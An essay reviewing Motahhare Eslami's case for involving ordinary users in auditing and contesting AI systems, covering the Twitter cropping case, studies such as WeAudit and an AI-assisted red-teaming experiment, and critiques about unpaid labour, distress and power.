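# Motahhare Eslami's case for user participation in AI accountability and its critics

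## Eslami's argument for involving users

Motahhare Eslami is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies how people understand and push back against the algorithms around them. Her earlier projects included a tool that showed Facebook users which of their friends' posts the site had filtered out of their feed. Much of her later work, most of it co-authored, concerns AI audits, including *Auditing AI* (2026), which she wrote with Sandvig, Aidinoff and eight others. Throughout this work, she argues that ordinary users should help to test, audit and contest AI systems because experts cannot foresee every use and every harm.

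### What an AI audit is

In an AI audit, auditors repeatedly and systematically probe a system's outputs to learn how it behaves and whom it may harm. They often cannot see the code, so they feed the system many inputs and look for patterns in the results. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, for example, searched Google for many names and found that advertisements for arrest records appeared more often beside names associated with Black people.

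Specialists run most audits. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023), which Eslami co-authored, uses a common classification based on who does the work. The organisation that made the system runs a first-party audit, paid experts to whom it gives access run a second-party audit, and outsiders with no contract, such as academics, journalists or government agencies, run a third-party audit. Members of the public sometimes take part, usually as paid online workers who complete small tasks in an audit that researchers have designed.

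Eslami's work groups auditing with testing and contesting, and the three are easily confused. Testing is just trying an input to see what the system does. Contesting means challenging an AI system's output or use and seeking a correction, remedy or withdrawal. Contesting has its own literature. *From Stem to Stern* (2024) covers legal scholars' proposals for a right to contest automated decisions and designers' attempts to make systems open to challenge from the start.

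The Apple Card dispute of November 2019 shows how auditing and contesting can have different results. The programmer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the new credit card had given him twenty times his wife's limit, although they filed joint tax returns. He was contesting a decision, and the card's operators later raised the couple's limit by hand. Determining whether the algorithm disadvantaged women in general required an audit. Other customers posted their own experiences, and New York's financial regulator investigated. About a year and a half later, it found no unlawful discrimination.

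### The Twitter cropping case

The best-known example of users auditing a system themselves comes from Twitter. It is central to Shen, DeVos and colleagues' *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), on which Eslami was one of two senior authors. Twitter used to crop photographs automatically to fit previews to a uniform size. A neural network predicted which part of a picture people were most likely to look at, and the preview centred on that part. The company said it had tested the service for bias before using it.

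On 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, tweeted that Zoom had failed to recognise the face of a Black colleague who was trying to use a virtual background. He posted a screenshot of the two of them side by side, and noticed that Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who had lighter skin. He swapped their positions in the picture and posted it again, but the preview still showed only him.

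Another user made a very long image with Senator Mitch McConnell at one end and Barack Obama at the other, and McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he was on. To test whether McConnell's red tie was the cause, the user swapped it with Obama's blue one, but McConnell appeared again. Others tried different backgrounds, different levels of contrast, cartoon characters and dogs. One participant wrote a script to post pairs of faces with a blank image between them. A Twitter engineer explained in the discussion that the cropping system did not use facial recognition.

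The tie test was a small but real experiment, because the user changed one feature and held the rest fixed. It ruled out the ties as the explanation, but not the other differences between the photographs. Another participant pointed this out, suggesting that a smile or glasses might explain the result and that someone should try darkening McConnell's face and lightening Obama's. The users had a strong suspicion and many suggestive examples. Specialists prompted by their tests later measured the model's unequal effects by race and gender in a statistical analysis.

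Twitter apologised within days, and in a blog post on 1 October it acknowledged that automatic cropping could cause harm and promised to rely on it less. It removed the algorithm in May 2021 and later held a public competition to find further biases in the code.

An earlier complaint about the same algorithm had led to no change. In January 2019 the news site VentureBeat tweeted a picture of two women and two men, and the preview cut off both women's heads and framed their chests. A handful of people joined the discussion, some mainly to argue over whether Twitter or VentureBeat was to blame. Shen and colleagues consider several explanations for the different outcomes, including the prominence of Black Lives Matter in 2020 and the ease with which users could copy and vary the Obama–McConnell test. They also note that the people who started the two audits had followings of similar size, so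 reach alone does not explain the difference. They leave the question open, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on users as a safeguard, since a complaint about a real problem can fail because too few people join in.

### Everyday algorithm auditing

Shen and colleagues named this kind of activity "everyday algorithm auditing", in which users notice, question and test harmful system behaviour in the course of ordinary use. Unlike online workers hired to do separate tasks, these users choose what to test and often talk to one another as they go. Shen and colleagues describe four phases: someone runs into a problem, usually by accident; they tell others; people form hypotheses and test them; and, if things go well, somebody fixes the system. An audit can stop at any phase or move back and forth between phases.

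Eslami and her coauthors assembled fifteen cases and examined four closely, the two from Twitter and two about online ratings. The ratings cases show that publicity is a poor guide to whether users have found a real problem. Small business owners suspected that Yelp hid their good reviews when they refused to buy advertising. They compared notes on Yelp's own forums, drew a lot of publicity and went to court, where they lost for lack of scientific evidence. Guests on Booking.com discovered that giving a hotel the lowest mark on every question still produced a score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could check this, but hardly anybody outside the site noticed. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1.

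Nine of the fifteen cases began with a researcher, an engineer, a programmer or a technology entrepreneur. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and define an everyday user by the setting rather than by a lack of skill. Sweeney, for example, began her audit after an ordinary search for her own name. The definition is reasonable, but it means the cases are better evidence for the value of being in the right situation than for the value of having no expertise.

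Li and colleagues then asked who does what in such an audit. They collected 17,984 tweets about four cases: Twitter's image cropping, the Apple Card, ImageNet Roulette and Portrait AI. ImageNet Roulette was an art project that labelled the faces in uploaded photographs, often offensively, to expose the biases of a widely used set of training images. Portrait AI redrew photographs as old European paintings and tended to turn people of colour white. The researchers sorted 1,800 tweets by hand into five roles and trained a classifier, 88% accurate, to sort the rest.

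| Role of the tweet | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesising (why the system behaves as it does) | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Evidence collection (test results, personal experience) | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Amplification (spreading news, bringing people in) | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Contextualisation (social or technical background) | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
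| Escalation (emotional reaction) | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

In the cropping case, hypotheses and evidence together made up about 15% of the tweets. Most of the rest was outrage and jokes, and about 94% of the 10,160 participants posted only once. Li and colleagues think the outrage helped because it drew in journalists and pushed the company to respond. That seems plausible, and it fits the Portrait AI case, which had the largest share of evidence but led only to an apology in the app's description, with no change to the algorithm. (Many of those "evidence" tweets came from people who wanted to show off their portraits.) Still, these are four prominent cases on one platform, and Li and colleagues say their figures cannot establish causes.

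### The argument in steps

Pieced together from the co-authored papers and her talks, Eslami's case for involving users runs roughly like this:

1. People use AI systems in more ways than a small group of experts can foresee.
2. Some harms arise only in a particular setting, or look like harms only to people who know that setting.
3. Users know their own uses, and many have lived experience that the experts lack.
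4. So experts working alone will miss harms that users could catch.
5. Therefore users should have a part in overseeing AI systems.

The first premise has become easier to defend since 2021. Twitter's cropping tool did one thing, whereas people ask chatbots for almost anything. *Supporting Participatory AI Auditing of Generative AI Systems*, an article that staff at Carnegie Mellon's Block Center for Technology and Society wrote after a conversation with Eslami, mentions uses from bedtime stories to slide decks. The staff conclude that a small group of experts can no longer audit such systems meaningfully on its own, a view clearly close to Eslami's, though the wording is theirs.

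To support the second premise, Shen and colleagues cite interviews that Kenneth Holstein, a frequent co-author of Eslami's, conducted with product teams. One team had spent months looking for gender and racial bias in image-captioning software. It learned only after release that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". Anyone who uploaded a picture of a mosque and cared what the caption said could have seen the mistake without technical skill.

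The third premise combines two kinds of knowledge. Lived experience helps a person recognise an insult or a stereotype, and a company could get more of it by hiring a more varied team. Knowledge of one's own use is harder to get by hiring, because it comes from using the product for one's own purposes over time, as habits change. The argument seems to depend more on this second kind. The Block Center staff refer to it when they describe non-experts as "experts in use cases, not just algorithms".

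Step 4 applies more to some harms than to others. Shen and colleagues distinguish problems that a single instance can establish from problems that only comparison can reveal. When Google Photos labelled a picture of Black people "gorillas", that one example was enough to establish the problem. Sweeney's advertisements required comparison, because one advertisement beside one name proves nothing about discrimination. Similarly, an Apple Card customer sees only her own limit and perhaps her husband's. Users are best able to identify the first kind of harm, and they need tools, numbers or expert help with the second.

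Users also need to know that the system exists. Li and colleagues point out that the people most affected by predictive policing, or by software that scores families for child-welfare risk, are usually not its users and have no access to it. In *PACE*, a 2024 proposal for a workshop that Eslami co-organised, Hassan, Asad and colleagues cite her finding that fewer than 10% of the public knew about one city's use of AI. The argument from users' knowledge is therefore weakest in some of the places where mistakes do the most harm.

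The move from step 4 to step 5 also needs more support, because finding a harm is different from overseeing a system. A company could accept every premise, add a button for reporting problems, and still make all the decisions itself.

### Knowledge and power

A separate, democratic argument is that people affected by an AI system should share power over it, whether or not they would notice anything that experts miss. This argument would still hold if automated tools one day caught every harm before release, whereas the argument from users' knowledge would not. It would also rule out an arrangement that the argument from knowledge allows, in which a company pays users for reports but gives them no say in what happens next.

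DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024), in *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, take up the democratic side of the argument. They gathered 96 documented cases in which people without direct control over an algorithm responded to harm from it. Some protected themselves, as the Booking.com guests did by adjusting their answers to lower a score. Others applied pressure, as in the protests against A-level exam grades generated by an algorithm, after which teachers' grades replaced them. Others prepared to respond later, like the food delivery workers in China who set up online groups to share tactics. They argue that organisations often fail to deal with such harms on their own initiative, and that members of the public who participate in AI rarely control the decisions. These cases are good evidence that power is unevenly distributed, but the claim that affected people should have more of it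 is a moral premise that the cases don't establish.

Both claims were present in 2021. Shen and colleagues already described user audits as a form of everyday resistance and as "counterpublics", the philosopher Nancy Fraser's term for arenas where marginalised groups work out their own opinions. The emphasis has varied since. In October 2023 Eslami and five others organised a workshop at CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work. In *Supporting User Engagement in Testing, Auditing, and Contesting AI*, Deng, Lam and colleagues (2023) justified the workshop mainly by developers' blind spots and listed the power imbalance between developers and users among the difficulties to discuss.

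Her talks put more emphasis on power. In *(Ir)responsible AI*, a talk at a Muslims in ML event at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024, Eslami spoke of users and affected people, "especially those whose voices are often unheard", taking part in the design and development of AI as well as its evaluation. In the undated abstract for *Designing AI That Matters*, a seminar at the University of California, Irvine, she calls her ideal "shared stewardship" and writes that democratic accountability "can scale when power and responsibility are shared". According to the accompanying biography, she aims to move responsible AI from work done on behalf of users to work done with and by them. The phrase "shared stewardship" does not specify who makes the final decision when users and a company disagree.

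### What Eslami and her co-authors concede

Shen and colleagues still see a role for experts. They suggest that a wide range of users might find problems first and that specialists could then investigate them systematically, but they warn that experts who intervene too heavily may take the audit away from the people who started it. They call their work "highly exploratory" and describe their account of how everyday audits unfold as a set of untested assumptions. They also say that, given the unequal power of users and platforms, holding companies to account will take law and policy too.

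The workshop organisers also acknowledged two years later that "we still know little about how to support effective user engagement". They suggested that regulation might reduce the burden on users. Eslami's project is built around WeAudit, a platform for comparing and reporting AI outputs that Deng, Wang and colleagues presented in *WeAudit* (2025). The Block Center staff report that users can address only some problems alone, and that in the project's next phase AI systems will help audit other AI systems while people keep the critical decisions. The staff also mention a worry about exploiting unpaid volunteers.

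DeVrio and colleagues concede that users got Twitter to change its cropping algorithm but had no power over the company. After Elon Musk took over Twitter, he disbanded its AI ethics team.

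## What users find and whether their audits can scale

Eslami's argument depends on the factual claim that experts working alone miss harms that users could catch. The Twitter cropping case makes the claim believable, but a sceptic can still doubt it, because the case is one famous success and audits in which users find nothing rarely become famous. A sceptic can also doubt that users could ever test enough of a system, since even a large crowd will try only a tiny share of the inputs that a chatbot accepts.

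### How users search

The early evidence on how users look for harm comes from *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), by DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, including Eslami. They asked 23 people to search Google Images while thinking aloud. For the next two weeks, participants kept a diary of anything online that looked like harmful bias, and some then met in small groups to discuss the diary entries.

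Participants relied heavily on their own experience of bias to decide where to look and how to interpret what they saw. They usually spotted the problems the researchers had expected, as well as others. For example, the researchers had chosen a search for wedding pictures because the results lacked same-sex couples, and many participants pointed out that disabled people were missing too.

The diaries produced 160 reports of mixed quality, and only 77 described a problem as both harmful and caused by an algorithm. One participant had searched for "pretty ear piercings" and seen only white women, while another complained that a search for "engineers" returned mostly civil engineers. The discussion groups picked both reports as priorities. The researchers paid $5 a report, up to $30, and encouraged people to send in doubtful cases, so the total is a poor measure of how often users encounter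 real harms. The number that came from ordinary use rather than deliberate searching, 74, is more informative, and it fits Eslami's argument that people learn about a system's faults by using it for their own purposes.

### WeAudit

DeVos and colleagues mostly let participants search in their own way. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) reports that some product teams were already experimenting with user audits, but they had little to guide them. Deng, Wang and colleagues designed WeAudit after preliminary work with 11 users and seven practitioners. It gives users an auditing procedure and passes their findings to practitioners.

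The procedure has six activities: explore, inspect, reflect, report, discuss and verify. Suppose a user wonders how Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, depicts nurses. She explores by trying different descriptions and inspects the pictures for anything troubling. She reflects on whether what she sees is harmful, and to whom, and writes a report. Other users can then discuss the report with her and help verify it. Users can see what others have tried and return to an earlier activity at any point. Discussion and verification matter most for harms that users can detect only by comparing results, because one odd picture of a nurse proves very little.

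In the main evaluation, 45 users audited Stable Diffusion for three weeks, and the researchers then interviewed 10 practitioners about the results. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) summarise the outcome favourably, writing that users found subtle failures that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and that practitioners considered the reports actionable and wanted to use them in their regular evaluations. Eslami and three other WeAudit authors also worked on this later paper.

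The practitioners' opinion has some value because people in their position would have to fix the problems. But practitioners who call a report actionable in an interview may not act on it. No expert team audited the same model alongside the users, so it is hard to establish that the failures users found would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The researchers also evaluated WeAudit as a whole, so the results can't show which of the six activities helped.

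### Checking users against a standard

*Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito et al., 2026), a study by researchers outside Eslami's group, compares the impacts users notice with experts' existing lists of AI harms. In workshops on two health-related AI applications, participants with no AI expertise named impacts that were missing from those lists. However, they needed help to carry out an audit, especially to measure the impacts they had named.

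Publicity for the study made stronger claims. In a news report, Quinn wrote that ordinary people can spot risks that technical audits "routinely overlook". In the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications*, Di Campli San Vito herself suggested that public vetting makes an application "much safer and more reliable" than software built in a hurry. The workshops are reasonable evidence that general lists of harms are incomplete, but not that an expert who examined these two applications would have missed the same impacts, or that either application became safer.

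Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, came closer to scoring users against experts. They recruited 110 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave them written descriptions of AI systems that governments might use, such as one that ranks applicants for public housing. Each person judged up to three of the 13 systems and said which groups each system might harm. The researchers had drawn up their own list of vulnerable groups for each system. Most participants (81.5%) named at least one group on the list, but on average they named only about half of the listed groups (51.6%). They usually named race and national origin where relevant, but often left out age and parental status.

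These figures damage Eslami's case less than they seem to. The researchers wrote the "expert" answers themselves and counted any other group a participant named as a false positive. Those groups included veterans and sexual minorities. Some of these answers may have been careless, but others may have been insights that experts lack, and the scoring treated both the same way. Participants also judged descriptions rather than working systems, and most had no personal stake in them. The study therefore tested whether people can reason about harm from descriptions, which they did moderately well, but it did not test what people learn by using a system.

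Another group in Scotland gave users a harder test. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to audit a search engine the researchers had built on a copy of Wikipedia. Participants raised plenty of concerns. One wrote "All dead? All men?" about the results for "famous doctor". In the last task, they searched for the painkiller Tylenol. The researchers had altered a biography that normally ranked 17th so that it appeared in the top five, and they showed only five results to make it easier to spot. Participants at first accepted the list as genuine and grew suspicious only after the facilitators had prompted them several times to look more closely.

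Rezk and colleagues think participants had come to trust the ranking software, which had just given much better results than a simpler rival. That is plausible, but one doctored page in one search is a small test, and experts might have missed it too. Taken with the other studies, the result suggests that users are good at recognising familiar kinds of unfairness but worse at noticing faults they have no reason to expect. The participants in the Google Images study also knew they were looking for bias, and interviewers asked them about it directly.

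None of these studies, from Eslami's group or outside it, compared what users and experts found when auditing the same working system. A fair comparison would give both groups equal time and have judges assess each finding without knowing who reported it. The evidence that users find real problems is fairly good, but without such a comparison, the stronger claim that they find problems experts would miss depends mostly on individual cases.

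### The problem of scale

No one can test every input to a chatbot, so an audit should aim to sample well. Suppose a harmful answer appears once in every 10,000 ordinary conversations. An audit that tries 500 typical inputs has about a 5% chance of finding it. Across 100,000 ordinary conversations, users will almost certainly see it, probably about ten times. The best argument from scale for involving users is that they outnumber any expert team and their inputs are the ones people actually use. But a user who sees the harmful answer still has to recognise it as harmful and take the trouble to report it.

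Organised events don't automatically share this advantage. Park and colleagues describe a public event at the DEF CON security conference where more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers tested chatbots. People trying to break a chatbot type different things from people who want help with everyday tasks, so the inputs from a large event aren't necessarily typical. Someone also has to read the many reports such an event produces, and the testing may expose volunteers to distressing material.

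Companies could instead let AI systems do the whole audit. One model writes the test inputs, another scores the answers, and the process can run all night. Park and colleagues object that automated testers overlook harms specific to a setting and may share the blind spots of the models they test. They propose keeping the users and giving them AI assistants.

### Adding AI agents

Park and colleagues, again including Eslami, call their system Human-Agent Audit Collaboration, or HAAC. They developed it over four months with advice from three industry practitioners and tried it on a shopping chatbot they had built. One AI agent suggests test inputs, and the user decides what to send and whether to continue. A second agent reads the finished conversation and flags possible failures, such as a claim that a herbal supplement helps manage blood sugar. A third drafts a report, which the user can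 edit before submitting. A fourth sorts the reports for practitioners, who decide which findings matter.

In February 2026, 71 students on a university course tested the chatbot for 12 minutes with the agents and 12 minutes without them. About half started without the agents. Most had never done red-teaming, but 46 were studying computer science, AI or software engineering, so the group was not representative of the public.

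| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs sent | 248 | 310 |
| Inputs that made the chatbot fail | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Kinds of failure tested per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Inputs rated high or critical in severity | 35 (14%) | 133 (43%) |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

The average success rate more than tripled, a difference too large to put down to chance. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and the other 35 had no successes in either condition.

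The meaning of "success" is less clear here. Park and colleagues counted a success when the student's final judgment was that the chatbot had failed, and they acknowledge that the AI assistance may have influenced that judgment. Students kept the flagging agent's failure category on 264 of the 275 turns it flagged (a turn is one test input and the chatbot's reply), and they submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. One student admitted, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it." The researchers then used another language model to extract the students' verdicts from their notes and final reports, so in the assisted condition one AI was often reading text that another AI had written and a student had approved.

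The counts are also hard to reconcile. The flagging agent flagged a failure on 275 of the 310 assisted turns, yet only 51 turns counted as successes. Students recorded the same category of failure as the agent on 264 turns, so at least 213 of these matches came from attempts that did not count as successes. Park and colleagues don't explain the gap. The agent may have raised too many false alarms, as some students complained, or students may have used the category to label what they were testing, whether or not the chatbot had failed. The unaided results give some support to the second reading, since students rated 35 turns as high or critical in severity but had only 11 successes. On either reading, the matches can't all be counted as confirmed failures.

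Even the inputs that students wrote themselves succeeded more often when they had AI help (12.9%, against 4.4% without it), a result that could support either side. Students may have learned from the agent's suggestions, as several said they had. But the same increase would appear if the AI had made students readier to call an answer a failure, or if the better testers were the ones who chose to write their own inputs. As a remedy, Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help.

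Individual students tried a wider range of approaches and products with the agents. But the group had already tested for all eight kinds of failure without help, including safety, privacy and bias, though it didn't necessarily find every kind. So the agents spread the work more evenly across students without adding new kinds of failure to test for. Some students felt that the suggestions narrowed their thinking, and one noticed starting to write in the same style after using a few. If thousands of users did this, a larger crowd would bring less variety than its size suggests.

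The agents and the shopping chatbot also ran on the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may share blind spots. The students were there to catch what the AI missed, and when they accept nearly everything it proposes, the audit is close to automated. The AI's help seems more promising at the start, when it gave ideas to people who had none, than at the end, when it did much of the judging for them.

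### What practitioners needed before acting

Park and colleagues then showed the students' results to four practitioners, who all worked at or with the same e-commerce platform. Three of the paper's authors work at eBay. The four practitioners had different priorities. One looked at severity before frequency. Another would escalate any privacy or fairness failure, however rare. A third started with the most common failures and asked whether the fault lay in the model or in a missing filter around it.

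Before acting on a finding, practitioners wanted to know what the audit had covered and how the finding had come about. One wanted to know who the auditors were. Ten failures in twelve attempts call for a different response from ten in a thousand. Practitioners also wanted to repeat a test that had exposed a problem, to see whether a fix had worked. A user's report that describes a bad answer but omits the exact conversation would not let them do this, even if the harm was real.

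Finally, the practitioners wanted evidence about the auditing agents themselves, including how recently anyone had updated them and whether the suggested tests were becoming repetitive. Checking the agents adds work that a purely human audit doesn't have. If the chatbot appears to fail less often in March than in February, it may have improved, or someone may have changed the agent that flags failures. One practitioner said of the changing work, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." Some of the four worried that companies would adopt such agents as a first step towards replacing human auditors altogether.

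## Who does the work and who benefits

In the WeAudit study, users tried an average of five sets of prompts for every report they submitted, and some tried many more. Many of those who searched a lot but submitted few reports wrote ones that practitioners found especially valuable. Deng and colleagues call the effort that the reports don't show "invisible labor". Companies would benefit from this work if they used it, so it matters what users get in return and which users do most of it.

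### The burden on users

The most direct criticism comes from the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms with civil society groups. In *Community-led AI Audits*, Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum argue that end-user and crowdsourced audits shift the burden onto individuals, who may lack the technical knowledge to investigate a problem and build a case. They add that such audits exclude people with poor digital access. Their criticism also covers companies' bounty challenges, and they cite a paper Eslami co-authored about practitioners who involve users. They don't discuss WeAudit, which gives users some help with investigating and reporting problems, including worked examples and a structured report form, though people who can't get online can't use it.

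Eslami's own argument strengthens this objection. She values users partly for their lived experience, and the relevant experience is often of discrimination. The people best able to audit an image generator for racism are therefore often the targets of that racism. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* concedes that these people are often already overburdened and more likely to be harmed by taking part, and that companies could co-opt their labour. The more an audit relies on lived experience, the more of the work falls to people whom AI systems already treat badly, while the company gets a better product.

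In the WeAudit study, Deng and colleagues recruited 84 online workers to check users' reports. On average, about 80% of checkers said they understood why the reporter found the output harmful. In a few cases, every member of the research team understood the harm but most checkers did not. The researchers suspect that these reporters belonged to marginalised groups with few members among the checkers. If so, users from these groups would have to explain more than others to be understood, though this is a guess about a handful of reports.

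### Community-led audits

Eticas's alternative is the community-led audit, in which an affected community helps choose the system and the questions, with expert support. It has nine steps:

1. Auditors and the community choose a system that affects the community and make a first check that they can get access to it.
2. They study how the system works and how people experience it.
3. They map everyone involved, from the developers to people affected indirectly.
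4. The auditors work out what data they can legally obtain.
5. They form alliances with community groups and plan the research with them.
6. Together they settle the scope, methods and timetable.
7. They collect data, with written consent for anything personal.
8. They analyse it, and community members may lead on the parts they know best.
9. They write recommendations the community can use to demand changes.

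Galdon-Clavell and colleagues advise planning from the start for what follows an audit, such as a lawsuit. The public summary, Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits*, also suggests publicity campaigns and teaching people how to challenge unfair decisions.

The third step can bring in people whom a system affects but who never use it. Eticas needed to reach such people when it audited RisCanvi, which estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Iridia, a group that defends prisoners' rights, found the right people to interview, built trust with them and conducted the interviews. Prison workers did not feel able to contradict RisCanvi's estimates. The people it affected most directly were the least aware that it existed, so a button for reporting problems would have done little for these prisoners.

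Another audit examined Azul, a system that Zurich Insurance Group created in Spain to price life insurance. Azul estimates a customer's age, smoking status and body mass index from a webcam image. Cedown Jerez, an organisation for people with Down syndrome, recruited participants to donate their data. This was a crowdsourced audit, the kind Eticas criticises. Participants still had work to do, but they already trusted the organisation that recruited them, and specialists handled the technical side.

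The method depends on building trust, which takes a long time, and none of its nine steps covers payment. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues also don't report that any of the systems in their three cases changed as a result. The third case, still in progress in January 2025, is about whether ride-hailing apps give Roma neighbourhoods worse prices or service. It relies on a map of Roma settlements from a Roma support organisation, because official records are poor and many Roma distrust government censuses. The map could endanger Roma people if someone hostile obtained it. Eticas recommends anonymising personal data and restricting access to the originals, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

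### Systems that adapt to each user

Auditors face a further difficulty when a system adapts to each user. In an August position paper, *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that audits run at one moment miss harms that emerge over many conversations. A traditional recommendation system chooses from a fixed set of items, but a chatbot that remembers its users can change its tone and assumptions for each of them. An auditor who opens a new account may never see the behavior that a long-standing user encounters.

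Cha criticises three assumptions behind many audits: that auditors can define harm outside real use, that members of a group agree about it, and that it stays the same over time. The argument concerns more ambiguous answers, not slurs or open abuse. For example, someone might at first welcome food recommendations from her culture and later find them reductive.

Cha argues that personalisation would burden some users much more than others, even if a system with enough personal data could learn what each user finds harmful. Earlier research found that language models tend to favour the views of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. People far from those defaults will probably get more bad answers, have to correct more of them, and reveal more about themselves in the process. They can refuse personalisation and be left with the defaults, but if they accept it the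 system may stereotype them.

In an example with invented people and numbers, Tom and Leila both ask a chatbot for advice about an ageing parent. The chatbot tends to assume that parents live apart from their children and will eventually move into a care home. This suits Tom, who corrects two answers out of 50. Leila corrects ten of hers, because her mother lives with her and the family regards a care home as abandonment. Tom's corrections reveal that his father dislikes stairs, while Leila's reveal her religion and her mother's immigration status, which affects what public help her mother can get. The chatbot may then bring religion into answers about wheelchairs, which Leila also has to correct. An auditor who asked one question from a new account might see only a sensible answer about care homes. Leila could report the problem, but the company might never fix it.

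Cha's paper contains no new data, and the claim about unequal labour is an inference from research on models' defaults. The inference is plausible, and researchers could test it by counting how often different users correct the same chatbot.

Cha credits WeAudit with helping users report harms in a form practitioners can act on, but objects that such projects consult people at particular points and mainly serve practitioners. That objection is fair to the main WeAudit session, in which users spent 40 minutes auditing an image generator, but less fair to everyday algorithm auditing, which takes place during ordinary use. Deng and colleagues also suggested building audit tools into AI products, and four of the 12 practitioners in the earlier interview study had already developed ways for users to report problems as they arose. Cha adds the demand that a report should improve things for the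 person who made it.

Under Cha's proposal, users could flag a harmful answer during a conversation and explain why if they wished, and the flag would shape later answers. They could also adopt, edit or reject descriptions of harm written by people with similar experiences. Leila could borrow another carer's explanation instead of writing her own, although the company would still learn something about her from her choice. Cha has not tested the idea and admits that users may not trust large companies with such information, and that companies could ignore or misuse it.

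### Unpaid work

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) critique participation in machine learning more broadly in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They point out that people already work for AI companies without being asked, for instance by identifying objects in pictures to prove they are human. They distinguish participation as work from participation as consultation, where designers ask for opinions in short projects, and participation as justice, where designers and communities work together for the long term. They also warn against "participation washing", in which an organisation uses the language of participation to hide exploitation. For participation as work, they recommend asking for consent, letting people opt out and offering compensation.

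In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) warn that participation can be co-opted and ask who should benefit most from it. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) repeat the complaint in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, writing that companies often use participants' contributions to refine their systems and increase profits. They take this point from earlier critics, including Birhane and Sloane, so their paper adds little independent evidence.

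User auditors at least know they are auditing, and some benefit from it. Four months after the WeAudit sessions, 15 of the 17 people who answered a follow-up survey said taking part had changed their awareness of how generative AI might cause harm. About half had since looked for bias in systems they used. But the researchers had contacted 37 people, and those who replied may have been the most interested.

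### Distress

Auditors sometimes have to look at disturbing material, and red-teaming may require them to invent it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares red-teamers with content moderators, who may screen thousands of graphic images or videos a day. Moderators who are exposed to such material more often tend to have greater lasting distress. Red-teamers face the added strain of role-playing with a model and helping to create the harmful exchange.

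*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) reports little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming, so the case that it harms people rests largely on the comparison with moderators. Someone who audits pictures for 40 minutes sees far less offensive material than a full-time moderator does. But a person who draws on her own experience of prejudice is looking for insults to people like herself, and brief exposure to those may hurt more.

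If an AI assistant wrote the hostile inputs, people might not have to invent them. Park and colleagues list psychological harm among the problems of human auditing, but they designed HAAC to address scale. They surveyed students about strategies and features, not distress, so the results can't show whether the assistance made auditing less distressing.

### Paying and supporting user auditors

Eslami's team wants to pay users and, according to staff at the Block Center for Technology and Society, is exploring rewards modelled on bug bounties, in which companies pay people who find security flaws. Bug bounties require security expertise, but WeAudit's rewards would be open to users without technical training. The staff warn that relying on volunteers, as Wikipedia does, risks exploiting unpaid labour. Deng and colleagues argue that the companies that benefit should pay, and that policymakers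 should encourage those companies to protect auditors from harmful exposure.

All 12 practitioners in the earlier interview study already paid user auditors. Paying them was fairly simple when the company set the task, but much harder when users decided what to explore. One team discussed paying for good feedback but dropped the idea because it couldn't define "good". A practitioner in the WeAudit study thought it was unfair to pay only for reports when people spend so long searching, but feared that paying for searches would reward people who only pretended to search.

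Suppose a company pays $5 per report, the rate in the Google Images diary study. Someone who tries 20 prompts and finds one serious problem would earn $5, while someone who submits four variations on a worked example would earn $20. One practitioner suggested bonuses for kinds of harm nobody had yet reported, which would help a little. Companies have plenty of experience paying for fixed tasks, but Eslami's team is still developing its payment scheme for open-ended audits.

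The WeAudit forum partly tested support from other users. Over three weeks, 17 of the 45 users posted 62 comments. Seven of the nine most frequent commenters had submitted only one or two reports, and some said they enjoyed commenting more than auditing. People will apparently take on lighter tasks when they have the choice. But the researchers chose university students as participants to avoid burdening marginalised communities at an early stage. That was considerate, but it leaves open whether sharing the work would help the people the critics worry about most.

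A larger test of AI help, in HAAC, mainly measured what auditors produce. AI-drafted reports may make writing easier for users, but they don't reduce the personal information users may have to reveal or change who benefits from users' work.

### Payment and power

Fair pay would address much of the complaint about unpaid work, but it wouldn't give users a say in what happens to their findings. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, analysed 80 papers on participatory AI and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most projects asked people about narrow details but did not let them make the key design decisions.

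Payment can pressure people who have little money, and a consent form does little to fix that. Sloane and colleagues describe contractors for Google offering small rewards for photographs of people from minority groups, and warn that such projects often offer people "compensation they are relatively powerless to refuse".

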